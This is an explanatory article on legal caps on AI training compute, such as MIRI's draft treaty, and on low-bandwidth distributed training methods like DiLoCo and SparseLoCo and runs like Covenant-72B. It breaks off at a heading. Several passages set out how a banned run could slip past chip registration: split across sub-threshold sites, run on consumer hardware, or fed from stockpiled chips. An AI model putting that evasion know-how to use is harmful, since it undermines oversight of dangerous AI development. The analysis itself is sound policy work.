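# Decentralized training and diffusing hardware as obstacles to enforcing AI compute caps

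## Compute caps and how they are meant to be enforced

A compute cap is a legal limit on the amount of computation anyone may use to train an AI model. Several groups that want to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at every cognitive task, have built their plans around such a cap, mostly for practical reasons. Nobody can tell from a half-trained model how dangerous the finished one will be, but training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips, and governments can in principle count those chips and monitor how their owners use them. Critics doubt that governments can ever count every chip, because developers are learning to train models across many separate sites and powerful hardware keeps reaching more owners.

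### What training compute is

An AI model of the current kind is a very long list of numbers, its parameters. During training, computers run text or other data through the model, measure how wrong its output was, and change every parameter slightly to make the error smaller. They repeat this a great many times, and nearly all of the work consists of adding and multiplying decimal numbers. One such operation is a FLOP (floating-point operation). The total number of FLOP in a training run is its training compute:

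> training compute = number of chips × speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved × time

Speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). The formula includes the "share achieved" because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

Nvidia's H100 is a data-centre chip that now serves as the usual unit of AI computing power. It performs about 2×10^15 FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic, a number format that gives up precision for speed. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of that speed for two years, or about 6.3×10^7 seconds, would perform 16 × 2×10^15 × 0.4 × 6.3×10^7, or roughly 8×10^23 FLOP. Thirty-two chips would perform the same amount in one year.

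The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues for halting work on superintelligence, explains why it chose to cap training compute in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. Its researchers would rather limit what models can do, as AI companies already do in their voluntary safety policies. Twelve companies had published such a policy by the time of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and the policies that METR, an AI evaluation group, first studied all used capability thresholds. But a developer discovers a model's capabilities only after training it, which is too late for a treaty against superintelligence. A developer can calculate training compute before the run starts, and an inspector can check it against the chips. Training compute also roughly tracks capability.

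Training compute only roughly tracks a model's capability. Better algorithms and data let a developer build an equally capable model with less compute. MIRI uses an estimate that the compute needed falls by about a factor of three each year, though its researchers suspect the recent rate is higher. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP four years from now would produce a model that takes about 8×10^25 FLOP to train today. Extra training after the main run and extra computation when people use the model also add capability, in ways that researchers understand less well. There is also no agreed method for counting FLOP in every case. Nobody knows how many FLOP it would take to train a superintelligence, so any cap in a treaty is a guess, as MIRI's researchers acknowledge about their own.

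### MIRI's draft agreement

The most detailed plan is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), a complete draft treaty by MIRI's governance team. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states that all ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, who would check that the training code used only methods from an approved list. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would be unrestricted.

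The draft would set a separate limit for existing models. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download the parameters of many of these. Since governments cannot take such models back, the draft would only limit how much people can improve them, by banning further training above 10^23 FLOP.

A ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3×10^24, and MIRI estimates that a run at the ceiling would cost around a million dollars. The authors set it low because they do not know how much compute makes training dangerous, and because they expected algorithms to improve for another year or two before any treaty took effect. They would also ban research that improves algorithms, since otherwise developers could train more capable models under the same cap each year.

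To enforce the cap, the coalition would have to know where the chips are. Scher and colleagues define a "covered chip cluster" as any set of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. Within 120 days, each state would have to find all such clusters on its territory, move them into declared facilities where necessary, and hand over a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and serial numbers. It would then update the register at least every 90 days. Inspectors would monitor the declared chips in person and with cameras and power measurements. If they could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

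The registration threshold of 16 H100s comes from the formula, assuming 8-bit arithmetic and 50% of full speed, which Scher and colleagues call realistic but optimistic. At that speed, 16 H100s take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. An owner just under the threshold could therefore do small runs easily, but a banned run would take years. The threshold also excludes hobbyists, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

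The registration threshold depends on the compute cap. A cap of 10^24 FLOP requires a threshold somewhere near 16 chips, while a cap of 10^26 FLOP would allow much larger clusters to go unregistered. Some readers of the draft think 16 chips is far too strict, but their argument is against the cap itself. They point out that a run of 5×10^26 FLOP, about the largest of 2025, would take 16 chips a thousand years, and that the models from such runs have not caused a catastrophe.

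A limit on clusters also needs a rule for when separate machines count as one cluster. Under the draft, chips belong together if they sit in the same place, if their owners have networked them to work on a job together, or if the connections between the machines total more than 25 gigabits per second. That threshold was meant to be faster than almost any home or office internet connection, so that ordinary people could not break the rule by accident. It was also meant to be well below the speed of the links inside AI data centres, because developers normally need those fast links for training and regard consumer connections as impractically slow. The assumption was that chips joined by anything under 25 gigabits per second could not usefully train a large model together. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that the draft already banned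 such pooling at any speed, but that a ban does not by itself provide a way to detect violations. MIRI's researchers have since added a memory limit to the definition.

### Caps in other plans

ControlAI, a London-based campaign group, relies on licences in its three-phase plan, *A Narrow Path*. National regulators with some independence from politicians would license AI developers and could stop training runs or permanently withdraw licences. Andrea Miotti, the group's founder, had earlier co-written *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. The treaty's main provision, like that of MIRI's draft, is an outright ban on developing systems above a set amount of compute.

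In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) proposes a hard cap on training compute and a limit on the rate of computation. He counts compute more broadly than MIRI's researchers, who count the operations in a process that changes a model's parameters. Aguirre also counts the compute used to prepare the data and, if an AI model produced the data, the compute behind that model, back to the point where a human made a significant change. A small model trained on the output of a huge one would therefore have a high total. The drawback is that an inspector has to reconstruct this history, whereas under MIRI's definition he mostly needs to know how many chips ran and for how long. Aguirre would build much of the enforcement into the hardware. *Keep the Future Human* describes chips that connect only to other chips on an approved list, which limits the size of any cluster, and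 chips that stop after a licensed amount of work until the owner gets a new permit.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2040* in July 2026. In its scenario, known as Plan A, the United States and China strike a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. Developers keep building better models under a slowly rising ceiling. According to Scott Alexander's summary in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, chip factories, buyers and data centres would all register and accept inspections. Data centres that train models would enter the size of their runs in a public database. The chips would eventually carry software that lets either government halt them.

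Plan A restrains capabilities mainly by limiting algorithms, and it allows the world's stock of chips to keep growing. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, objected that these chips are "dry tinder", since developers could quickly use them for forbidden research if the deal collapsed. Thomas Larsen (2026), one of the plan's writers, concedes in *Plan A*, a list of follow-up work, that limiting mainly compute instead would answer the objection and be easier to enforce.

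Since November 2026, some people in the industry have suggested limiting something else. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies agree not to train models below a certain pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. His counterpart at Anthropic, Jared Kaplan, welcomed the idea in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) but pointed out that this loss does not reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) adds that developers could game the measure. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) suggests letting each company use at most 15% of its compute to make models more capable.

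All of these still require accounting for chips. Eli Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that the way to cheat on almost any such limit is to do the prohibited work on compute that nobody effectively monitors.

### Thresholds that only trigger duties

Existing laws also set FLOP thresholds, but these trigger extra obligations and do not cap training. EA Crux Project's *Compute Thresholds* puts the threshold in the European Union's AI Act at 10^25 FLOP. The law presumes that a general-purpose model above it poses systemic risk, and the developer must notify the European Commission, test the model and reduce the risks. These duties began to apply in August 2025. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers above 10^26 FLOP to report serious safety incidents and places further duties on the largest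 companies. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required developers to report runs above 10^26 FLOP, or above 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

A crude measure can be good enough for deciding which models to examine. Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that compute is the best available way to identify models that deserve a closer look. If a compute threshold flags a harmless model, the developer has to do some paperwork, and regulators can then examine the model itself. A cap has no second stage of review, so setting it at the wrong level either forbids something useful or permits something dangerous.

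The higher of these thresholds is already becoming outdated. In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 10 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. But in early December 2026, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 FLOP, many of them much less. The Chinese technology outlet Synced (机器之心) reported his statement in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user backslashN called the disclosure very bad news for treaties that rely on verifying compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's strongest models may still have used more, since McCandlish said only "most". Even so, a cap at 10^26 FLOP would have allowed many of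 the frontier models of 2026.

### Why large clusters can be tracked

Large clusters are conspicuous. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw up to 70 megawatts before cooling, and they fill buildings that appear in planning records, news reports and satellite images. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centres down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about data centres of 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100. MIRI's researchers think governments probably can't reliably monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s, MIRI's own registration threshold.

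The table below shows those judgements and the time each cluster would need for a run, using MIRI's assumptions of 8-bit arithmetic and 50% of full speed.

| H100s | 10^24 FLOP (MIRI's cap) | 10^25 FLOP (EU line) | 10^26 FLOP (California's line) | Chance of finding the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 20 years | 200 years | poor |
| 100 | 4 months | 3 years | 32 years | becoming difficult |
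| 1,000 | 12 days | 4 months | 3 years | unclear |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 12 days | 4 months | probably good |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 28 hours | 12 days | very good |

Finishing a run of 10^26 FLOP within a few months takes around 10,000 H100s, and a cluster of that size is hard to hide. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes 100 H100s over the same period. MIRI's low cap offers more protection against models with unexpected capabilities, but it also bans training on clusters that are much harder to detect. MIRI's researchers knew this when they set the cap and gave the detection problem little weight.

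That is why the plans rely more on tracking chips from the factory than on searching for buildings, since very few companies can make the chips. Nvidia designs the great majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced ones. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), from a United Nations advisory board, also stresses this concentration. Only the Dutch firm ASML builds the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three companies dominate the fast memory attached to the chips. Inspectors at a handful of plants could record nearly every new AI chip and follow it to a declared data centre. Scher and colleagues note that China is an exception because it has its own emerging supply chain, though it would be a founding member of their coalition.

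### Where the tracking could fail

A developer could divide a banned training run among many sites, each with no more than 16 H100-equivalents, and connect them over the internet. No site would appear on a register, and if inspectors happened to find one, its owner could deny that it was part of a larger run.

Developers could also use hardware that the rules don't cover, such as the graphics cards in gaming computers. These cards are weak and scattered today, but Scher and colleagues expect that widespread consumer computers will eventually become dangerous if algorithms keep improving at the historical rate. They doubt that monitoring those computers would be feasible or desirable.

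Finally, a government or company could set chips aside before the count begins or smuggle them past it afterwards. Scher and colleagues disagree with those who expect this problem to fade as new, tracked chips come to far outnumber the old stock, because a stockpile big enough to train a dangerous model stays big enough however many other chips are made.

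## How training works over slow connections

MIRI is right that links below 25 gigabits per second are too slow for ordinary training. But since 2023 researchers have published methods that cut the traffic between sites several hundredfold. In their tests, these methods usually produce a somewhat worse model for the same compute, and the gap widens as the number of replicas grows.

### Why ordinary training needs fast links

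Developers normally spread training over many chips with data-parallel training. Each replica, a full copy of the model, takes a different share of a batch of text and computes a gradient, which is a list with one small correction for every parameter. The replicas then exchange gradients, and every replica applies the average:

> g = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_M) / M
>
> θ ← θ − γ × g

M is the number of replicas, θ is the model's parameters, and γ is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. Most real runs use a refinement of this rule, AdamW, which also divides each correction by the usual size of recent corrections to the same parameter. Since every replica applies the same average, the copies stay identical, and the result is the same as if one enormous machine had processed the whole batch. The drawback is that every replica has to send and receive a gradient at every step, and a gradient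 contains one number for each of the model's parameters.

Training a large model by exchanging gradients over home internet connections is impractical. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) considers a hypothetical case in which replicas of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, exchange gradients at 60 megabits per second (Mbps), a typical home upload speed.

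> 14.8 trillion tokens ÷ 63 million tokens per batch ≈ 235,000 steps
>
> 2 × 671 billion parameters × 32 bits ÷ 60 Mbps ≈ 8 days per step
>
> 235,000 steps × 8 days ≈ 5,000 years

The factor of 2 covers sending the gradient and receiving the average. By the same arithmetic, such a connection could synchronize a model of at most about 600 million parameters in ten minutes.

Much faster connections would still not be enough for ordinary training across several data centres. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) simulated this for the same DeepSeek model in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*. They found that the links between sites would have to carry 324 gigabits per second, 13 times the limit in MIRI's draft, for the chips to spend even half their time computing.

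### DiLoCo

The obvious way to train over slow connections is to exchange results less often. Copies of the model train separately for a while, and then the system averages them. Researchers have reinvented versions of this method for decades, and Charles and colleagues trace it back to a 1993 method by Olvi Mangasarian and Mikhail Solodov. Today it is best known as local SGD and as federated averaging, which trains a model on data that stays on many separate devices. Most researchers who tried this let the copies train for no more than about 20 steps before averaging them.

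At Google DeepMind, Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, adapted the idea to language models and stretched the gap to hundreds of steps. The name is short for "distributed low-communication". One round goes like this:

1. Every replica starts from the same shared parameters, θ.
2. Each replica m takes H training steps alone, on its own share of the data, with AdamW. It ends at its own version of the parameters, θₘ.
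3. Each replica works out how far it has moved. The difference is its pseudo-gradient: Δₘ = θ − θₘ.
4. The replicas exchange pseudo-gradients and average them: Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_M) / M.
5. A second update rule, the outer optimizer, applies the average to the shared parameters, and the next round starts from the result:

> v ← β × v + Δ
>
> θ ← θ − α × (Δ + β × v)

H is the synchronization interval. The momentum v is a running total of past averages in which β makes older rounds count for less, and α is a second learning rate. Suppose a parameter starts at 1.00 and two replicas move it to 0.90 and 0.94. Their pseudo-gradients are 0.10 and 0.06, which average to 0.08. With α = 1 and no momentum, the outer step sets the parameter to 0.92, the plain average of the replicas' values. If earlier rounds also lowered the parameter, momentum lowers it further.

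A pseudo-gradient is the same size as a gradient, so each exchange sends as much data as before, but the replicas make only one exchange every H steps. In the main 2023 experiment, eight replicas of a 150-million-parameter model trained with H = 500 and so exchanged 500 times less data. DiLoCo reached a perplexity of 15.02, against 15.30 for data-parallel training with the same compute and data. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. At H = 1,000, perplexity was only 2.9% worse than at H = 50, with a twentieth of the traffic.

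In Epoch AI's example, exchanging data only every 500 steps would reduce the number of exchanges from 235,000 to 470. At 8 days each, they would still take more than ten years. Training over such connections is practical only if each exchange also sends less data.

### Smaller messages

One way to shrink a pseudo-gradient is quantization, or storing each number in fewer bits. Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, cut each number from 32 bits to 4, one for the sign and three for the rough size, and found no loss of quality in models of up to a billion parameters. The replicas compress only what they send and still do the averaging in 32 bits. The compressed message is eight times smaller, which would cut the ten years to a little over one.

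Sparsification goes further by sending only the largest values and treating the rest as zero. When the same team tried this, quality fell clearly more than it did with rounding. Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, found a way around the problem. Their method, SparseLoCo, replaces DiLoCo's shared momentum with a technique called error feedback, in which each replica keeps a private record, eₘ, of everything it has not yet sent:

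> eₘ ← β × eₘ + Δₘ
>
> message = the largest few percent of the values in eₘ, rounded to 2 bits
>
> eₘ ← eₘ − message

A correction too small to send in one round stays in the record, and later corrections in the same direction add to it until it is large enough to send. The record therefore provides much of the effect of momentum, which improves training a good deal. In the team's tests, plain DiLoCo reached a loss of 2.76 with outer momentum and 2.87 without it, where a lower loss means better predictions.

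The team compared the methods on a 512-million-parameter model with eight replicas and used H = 15 for the methods that train locally. Nous Research's DeMo compresses the data but exchanges it at every step. The totals below are message size times number of exchanges.

| Method | Size of each message | Exchanges | Total | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-parallel | 1.02 GB | 2,445 | 2.5 TB | 2.69 |
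| DiLoCo | 512 MB | 163 | 84 GB | 2.76 |
| DeMo, sending 0.78% of values | 10 MB | 2,445 | 24 GB | 2.83 |
| SparseLoCo, sending 3.12% of values | 17 MB | 163 | 2.8 GB | 2.70 |
| SparseLoCo, sending 0.78% of values | 5.5 MB | 163 | 0.9 GB | 2.79 |

SparseLoCo reached a loss within 0.01 of ordinary training when it sent only 3.12% of the values, which reduced the data sent by a factor of about 900. Cutting the message by another two thirds raised the loss by about 0.09, so further compression begins to harm training fairly abruptly.

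### Training while the data is in transit

In the original DiLoCo, replicas stop training while they exchange pseudo-gradients. Each replica sends its whole pseudo-gradient in one burst, so the link must be fast enough for the burst even though it is idle the rest of the time.

Streaming DiLoCo, the 2025 method that introduced the 4-bit messages, fixes both problems. It divides the model into three-layer fragments and synchronizes them one at a time on a staggered schedule, which cut the peak traffic of a 24-layer model eightfold. Replicas also keep training while a fragment is in transit and blend the update in when it arrives. Delays of up to ten steps raised the loss by less than 0.2%.

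The team trained a billion-parameter model this way on 25 billion tokens, with H = 100. The replicas exchanged 1.10 terabytes of data, compared with 441 terabytes for data-parallel training, and the final loss was 2.66, compared with 2.67. The team calculated that over a link of one gigabit per second, Streaming DiLoCo would take 0.88 hours and data-parallel training 109 hours. With unlimited bandwidth, training would take 0.67 hours. The main experiments used only two replicas, though, which is the easiest case for any method of this kind.

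DiLoCo also uses more memory than ordinary training. Training with AdamW stores three numbers per parameter: the parameter itself and two running averages. DiLoCo adds the shared parameters from the start of the round and the outer momentum, for a total of five, or two thirds more. Streaming DiLoCo needs these extra numbers for only one fragment at a time, so it can keep the rest in the host computer's ordinary memory. For a model of 100 billion parameters, it then needs about 2% more accelerator memory.

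Both of these methods still require the replicas to work in lockstep, so one slow or broken site delays all the others. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026), by a Google team in April 2026, describes a method in which replicas never wait for each other. A central program, the syncer, runs on ordinary processors and holds the shared parameters. When a fragment is due, the syncer collects it from whichever replicas are ready within a short grace period, averages the copies, and sends the result back. The average gives more weight to replicas that processed more data and leaves out missing replicas until they return.

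The team tested this by simulating chip failures. They assumed that each chip fails about once a year, so a system of 1.2 million chips would have more than one failure a minute on average. Eight decoupled replicas kept 88% of the computing capacity doing useful work. Data-parallel training kept 58% when it could continue without the failed chips, and 27% when it could not. Google's announcement uses the lower figure for comparison. With eight replicas, models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters also matched data-parallel training on standard benchmarks.

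*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronization would have allowed. In the team's simulation, training across eight data centres takes 0.84 gigabits per second, against 198 for the data-parallel method. Both *Decoupled DiLoCo* figures are for connections between professional data centres, and the average home connection is far slower, but they are still well under MIRI's 25 gigabits per second.

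Decoupling also lets a run use whatever hardware is available. The team mixed two generations of Google's own AI chips, with the fastest replicas running 18% faster than the slowest, and matched the quality of a run in which all replicas waited for each other. In another test, they started with four replicas and at times raised the number to sixteen. The run finished in 62% of the original time, with the same total compute and no clear loss of quality. Other groups are working on the same bottleneck without a central program. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, replaces exact averaging with approximate mixing, so a late or failed exchange does less harm.

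### Splitting the model between nodes

All the methods so far require a node, or a group of nodes with fast links between them, to hold a full replica of the model, which takes a lot of memory. At 16 bits per parameter, a 671-billion-parameter model takes up about 1.3 terabytes, not counting the optimizer's state.

The alternative is model parallelism, in which each node holds only part of the model. Epoch AI reviews several versions. In SWARM, which Max Ryabinin and colleagues published in 2023, each node handles a few of the model's layers. It receives the output of the previous layers (the activations), computes its own, and passes them on. The gradients later travel back along the same path. This lets machines with little memory join a run without limiting the size of the model. Other researchers use mixture-of-experts models, which consist partly of separate sub-networks called experts,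 and place different experts on different nodes.

Unlike DiLoCo, model parallelism needs an exchange at every step, because a layer can't start until the layer before it has finished. Developers therefore have to make the activations they send very small. Pluralis Research trains its models so that the activations at each layer fit into a small set of directions, which makes them up to 100 times smaller, and has trained a model with 8 billion parameters this way. *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs (2026)* combines the two approaches by splitting a model into stages and applying SparseLoCo to each stage separately.

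### Why reinforcement learning needs little communication

The methods above are for pretraining. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the model writes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and an update to the model makes the better attempts more likely. Epoch AI explains that writing the attempts takes more chip-hours than computing the update because memory speed limits how fast the chips can write them.

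Writing the attempts is also easy to distribute, because a node that does only this sends back text instead of gradients. An attempt of 10,000 tokens takes up some tens of kilobytes. Nodes receive more data than they send, since each needs the updated model from time to time. A model of 32 billion parameters takes up 64 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, which would take more than two hours to download at 60 Mbps.

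Asynchronous reinforcement learning makes the delay tolerable. Nodes keep generating attempts with an older version of the model, often two to five updates behind, while the new one downloads. The company Prime Intellect trained its 32-billion-parameter INTELLECT-2 this way. The nodes that generated attempts used four times as much compute as those that updated the model, partly because the developers discarded every group of attempts that contained nothing to learn from. A small cluster in one place can compute the gradients for the updates. The method requires a model that has already been pretrained.

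### What is lost

The 2023 experiments seemed to show that more replicas were better, since perplexity improved as the team went from 1 to 16. But every extra replica brought its own data and its own compute, so this says nothing about efficiency. Charles and colleagues made the fair comparison two years later. They fixed the total number of tokens for each model, divided the same work between 1, 2, 4 or 8 replicas, and compared the final loss with that of data-parallel training, using H = 30 throughout:

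| Parameters | 1 replica | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 180 million | −0.2% | +0.3% | +1.1% | +2.3% |
| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not run |

DiLoCo's performance loss relative to ordinary training grows with the number of replicas and shrinks with the size of the model. With a single replica, DiLoCo slightly outperforms ordinary training because the outer momentum helps even when there is nothing to average.

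These percentages look tiny, but loss falls so slowly as compute rises that a small gap represents a lot of wasted computation. Charles and colleagues fitted a formula to their results, with N for the number of parameters and M for the number of replicas:

> loss ≈ 19.2 × N^(−0.0985) × M^(0.0116)

Going from one replica to eight raises the predicted loss by 2.4%. Offsetting this would take a model about 1.28 times larger. In these experiments, training data grows in proportion to model size, so compute grows with the square of model size, and the larger model needs about 1.6 times as much compute (1.28 squared). Epoch AI estimates from the same results that the compute multiplier is 1.5 at 8 nodes and, if the trend continues, 6 at 10,000 nodes, where the fitted formula gives about 9.

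Neither figure for 10,000 nodes deserves much weight. Both extend a trend measured on at most eight replicas to a number more than a thousand times larger. The formula also predicts that going from one replica to eight carries a 2.4% penalty for models of every size, but the measured penalty fell from 4.0% for the smallest model to 1.5% for the model of 2.4 billion parameters. Charles and colleagues found that formulas in which model size and the number of replicas interact made better predictions. Epoch AI's estimate is therefore probably too pessimistic for large models trained at a few sites.

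The 2025 formula is much too optimistic for many replicas of a small model. *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling* (Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues, October 2026) reports tests with up to 96 replicas, again at equal compute. With AdamW, a 512-million-parameter model trained by 96 replicas ended with a loss of 2.958, 12% worse than data-parallel training. Ordinary training of a 178-million-parameter model reached a lower loss, 2.880, with an eighth of the compute. Splitting the work 96 ways therefore wasted more than seven eighths of the compute, while the formula would have predicted a waste of about two thirds.

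In the same tests, the researchers avoided most of the damage by changing only the inner optimizer, the rule that each replica uses for its local steps. The penalty at 96 replicas was 7.7% with Muon, a newer rule that adjusts each matrix of parameters as a whole, 4.4% with SOAP, and 2.1% with SPlus. Each penalty is measured against the same rule's data-parallel result. Compared with the best data-parallel result of any rule, the 96 replicas using SPlus needed slightly more than twice the compute to reach the same loss.

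They explain the differences by arguing that much of the loss comes from noisy gradients, not from replicas drifting apart between exchanges. Even when 64 replicas averaged after every step, AdamW ended up about 10% behind ordinary training. Each replica sees only a 64th of the batch, so its gradient is noisy. AdamW scales that gradient before the averaging, and averaging 64 separately scaled updates gives a different result from scaling the averaged gradient. SOAP and SPlus spread the noise evenly over all directions in which the parameters can move, so averaging cancels it more effectively. If this is right, rescuing a run with many replicas would take a better optimizer, not more frequent exchanges.

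Changing the outer step also helps. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (Horoi, Thérien et al., 2026) introduces IsoLoCo, which borrows a technique for merging fine-tuned models because averaging replicas is a similar problem. IsoLoCo evens out the strength of each matrix's averaged pseudo-gradient across directions, so that a few directions no longer dominate. In tests with up to 128 replicas, it consistently beat DiLoCo, by a margin that grew with the number of replicas.

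No study in this group has yet trained a large model with many replicas. Google's tests of Decoupled DiLoCo went up to 9 billion parameters, but they compared its quality with data-parallel training at eight replicas. The tests with 96 replicas stopped at 512 million parameters.

### Why larger models lose less

Belilovsky and colleagues found that the penalty shrank with model size for every optimizer, which is the best reason to expect such a run to do better than the small ones. At 64 replicas, the penalty for AdamW fell from 11% at 178 million parameters to 9% at 512 million, and for SPlus from 3.1% to 1.4%. Douillard and colleagues suggested in 2023 that larger models interfere with each other less when averaged. Batch size probably also plays a part, because larger models train well on larger batches, which give each replica more text per step and a less noisy gradient. In the 2026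 tests, each of the 64 replicas processed about 8,000 tokens per step for the smaller model and about four times as many for the larger one.

Larger models can also make better use of a slow link, because of what researchers call the square-cube law. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ operations, but the result has only n² numbers to send. Doubling n makes the computing take eight times longer and the sending four times longer, so sending takes up a smaller share of the time. In simulations by Charles and colleagues with H = 100, a 10-billion-parameter model needed 1.4 gigabits per second between sites to keep its chips computing half the time. The 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek model is 67 times larger but needed only 4.3 gigabits per second.

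This advantage depends on each step taking longer as the model grows. The simulation allowed 0.8 seconds per step for the smaller model and 20 for the larger. A developer who wants to finish a bigger run in the same time has to add chips, which shortens the steps again. Epoch AI estimates that doubling a model's size, with computing power increased to match, cuts the computing time between exchanges by almost 40% and doubles the time each exchange takes. In Prime Intellect's 10-billion-parameter INTELLECT-1 run, nodes computed for about 38 minutes and then synchronized for 7. Epoch AI estimates that if the nodes had done both at once, they could have trained a model about 2.7 times larger over the same connections before synchronizing took longer than computing.

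## What has been trained over the internet, and how fast it is growing

Covenant-72B is the largest known model that independent owners have trained by pooling hardware over the internet. Covenant AI, a group that develops AI on a blockchain, announced it in March 2026. The model has 72 billion parameters, and its training used about 4.8×10^23 FLOP, roughly half of MIRI's proposed cap. A later project began training a bigger model but stopped after two days.

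That total comes from the usual estimate of pretraining compute:

> training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens
>
> 6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8×10^23 FLOP

For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make the prediction and about four to compute the gradient.

### Covenant-72B

The Covenant-72B run used SparseLoCo (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026). Anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, enough to hold a full replica of the model, could join as a peer. In each round, a peer trained alone for 30 steps, which took 20 minutes. It then uploaded a compressed pseudo-gradient to a commercial cloud storage service and downloaded the other peers' contributions. This exchange took 70 seconds on average, so the chips spent 94.5% of their time computing.

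Of every 4,096 values in its pseudo-gradient, a peer sent only the largest 64, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position:

> (4,096 × 32 bits) ÷ (64 × 14 bits) ≈ 146

The messages were therefore 146 times smaller than full ones. Peers also sent them only once every 30 steps, so they sent about 4,400 times less data than ordinary training would have required.

The stated limits of 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads were probably meant to be in megabytes, which would make the connections eight times faster. A compressed pseudo-gradient for this model is about 2 gigabytes, so a peer that downloads 17 of them in 70 seconds needs almost 4 gigabits per second. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), a post by a blockchain vendor, describes the peers as miners on home internet connections, but few homes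 have connections that fast or eight B200s.

The run used Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in its own currency, TAO. Since the peers were strangers, a program called Gauntlet checked their work by measuring how much each contribution lowered the model's loss on a sample of text. On average, 24.4 peers submitted work in each round and Gauntlet accepted 16.9, with a maximum of 20. At least 70 peers took part over the run, but fewer were active at any one time than the team had planned for, and the team had to extend the training schedule. Judging by the batch sizes and round lengths, the run must have taken around 80 days.

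Covenant-72B was competent by the standards of a few years earlier. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. Meta's Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model trained on almost twice as much text, scored 65.6%, and K2, a 65-billion-parameter model trained on a conventional cluster, scored 65.5%. Covenant-72B did worse than both on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. *ImportAI 449* (2026) describes it as a model that people would have been pleased to use in 2023 or 2024 but that might seem a bit old-fashioned in 2026.

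### Earlier runs

Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1, from late 2024, was much smaller. Up to 14 nodes, each with eight H100s, used DiLoCo to train 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, which took about 6×10^22 FLOP. The nodes exchanged 8-bit pseudo-gradients every 100 steps and spent about 82% of their time computing. Only approved participants could join. The model scored 32.7% on MMLU, below the 41.7% of Llama 2 7B, a smaller model that Meta trained on twice as much text. Epoch AI compares it more fairly with Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a conventionally trained model from around the same time that took a similar amount of compute, and finds the two about level on its index of model capabilities.

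Nous Research's Consilience 40B shows that a large compute total doesn't guarantee a good model. By the same formula, training it on 1.2 trillion tokens took about 2.9×10^23 FLOP, nearly five times as much as INTELLECT-1. But the checkpoint that Lidin and colleagues tested did worse than INTELLECT-1 on all seven benchmarks. It scored 24.2% on MMLU, where guessing would get about 25%. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of Nous's communication method from the effects of its data and training recipe.

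### Smaller machines

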